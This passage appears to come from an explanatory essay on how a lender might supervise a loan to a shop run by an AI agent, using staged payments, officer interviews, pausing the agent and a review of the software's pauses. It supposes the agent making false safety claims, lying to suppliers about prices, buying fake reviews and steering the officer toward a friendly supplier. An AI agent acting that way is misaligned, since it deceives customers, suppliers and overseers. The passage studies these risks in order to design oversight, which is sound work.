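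| Assessment | Estimates the chance of repayment; compares safety claims with the manufacturers' certificates | Nothing yet |
| Approval | Shows the officer its estimate and any warnings | The officer interviews the owner and approves or refuses |
| Payment | Pays approved suppliers directly in four stages of $5,000 | The owner approves any new supplier |
| Monitoring | Pauses the next stage after unpaid refunds or unanswered safety complaints | The officer decides whether to resume or end the loan |

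The officer should speak to the owner rather than the agent, because the agent could probably answer every question fluently. During the call, the officer asks the owner to pause the agent, and the lender's software messages the agent to confirm that it has stopped, which is better evidence than a sworn statement. The officer also asks who writes the shop's safety claims, who checks them, and what customers have complained about, and records the reasons for the decision.

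The officer can refuse a loan that the software would approve, but needs a colleague's agreement to approve one that the software would refuse. Chen and colleagues found that Chinese loan officers overruled their software mainly to lend more, and this rule would counter that tendency.

Paying in stages limits what the agent can do before anyone notices a problem. If it starts making false safety claims after the first payment, the lender still holds $15,000 of the loan. Sending the money directly to suppliers prevents the agent from spending the loan on fake reviews, although it could still pay for them with sales revenue.

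The software can pause payments by itself, because a delay may matter when customers are at risk, but it can't end the loan. If it wrongly paused 2% of honest shops each month, about one in five would have at least one false alarm over a year. The officer therefore has to review each pause within a day or two, or the check would seriously damage good businesses.

This design might catch the false safety claims, either when the software compares them with the certificates or when the officer asks about them. It probably wouldn't reveal that the agent had lied to suppliers about competitors' prices, unless a supplier complained. A call to a supplier would help, but the agent could suggest one it had treated well.

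The lender could afford the interview, but it would still be tempted to skip the awkward questions and approve profitable loans that harm others, because it competes with other lenders. A bank regulator could reduce that temptation by requiring all the banks it supervises to hold the interview and record the reasons for each decision, but an owner who disliked the questions could still go to a lender it doesn't supervise.
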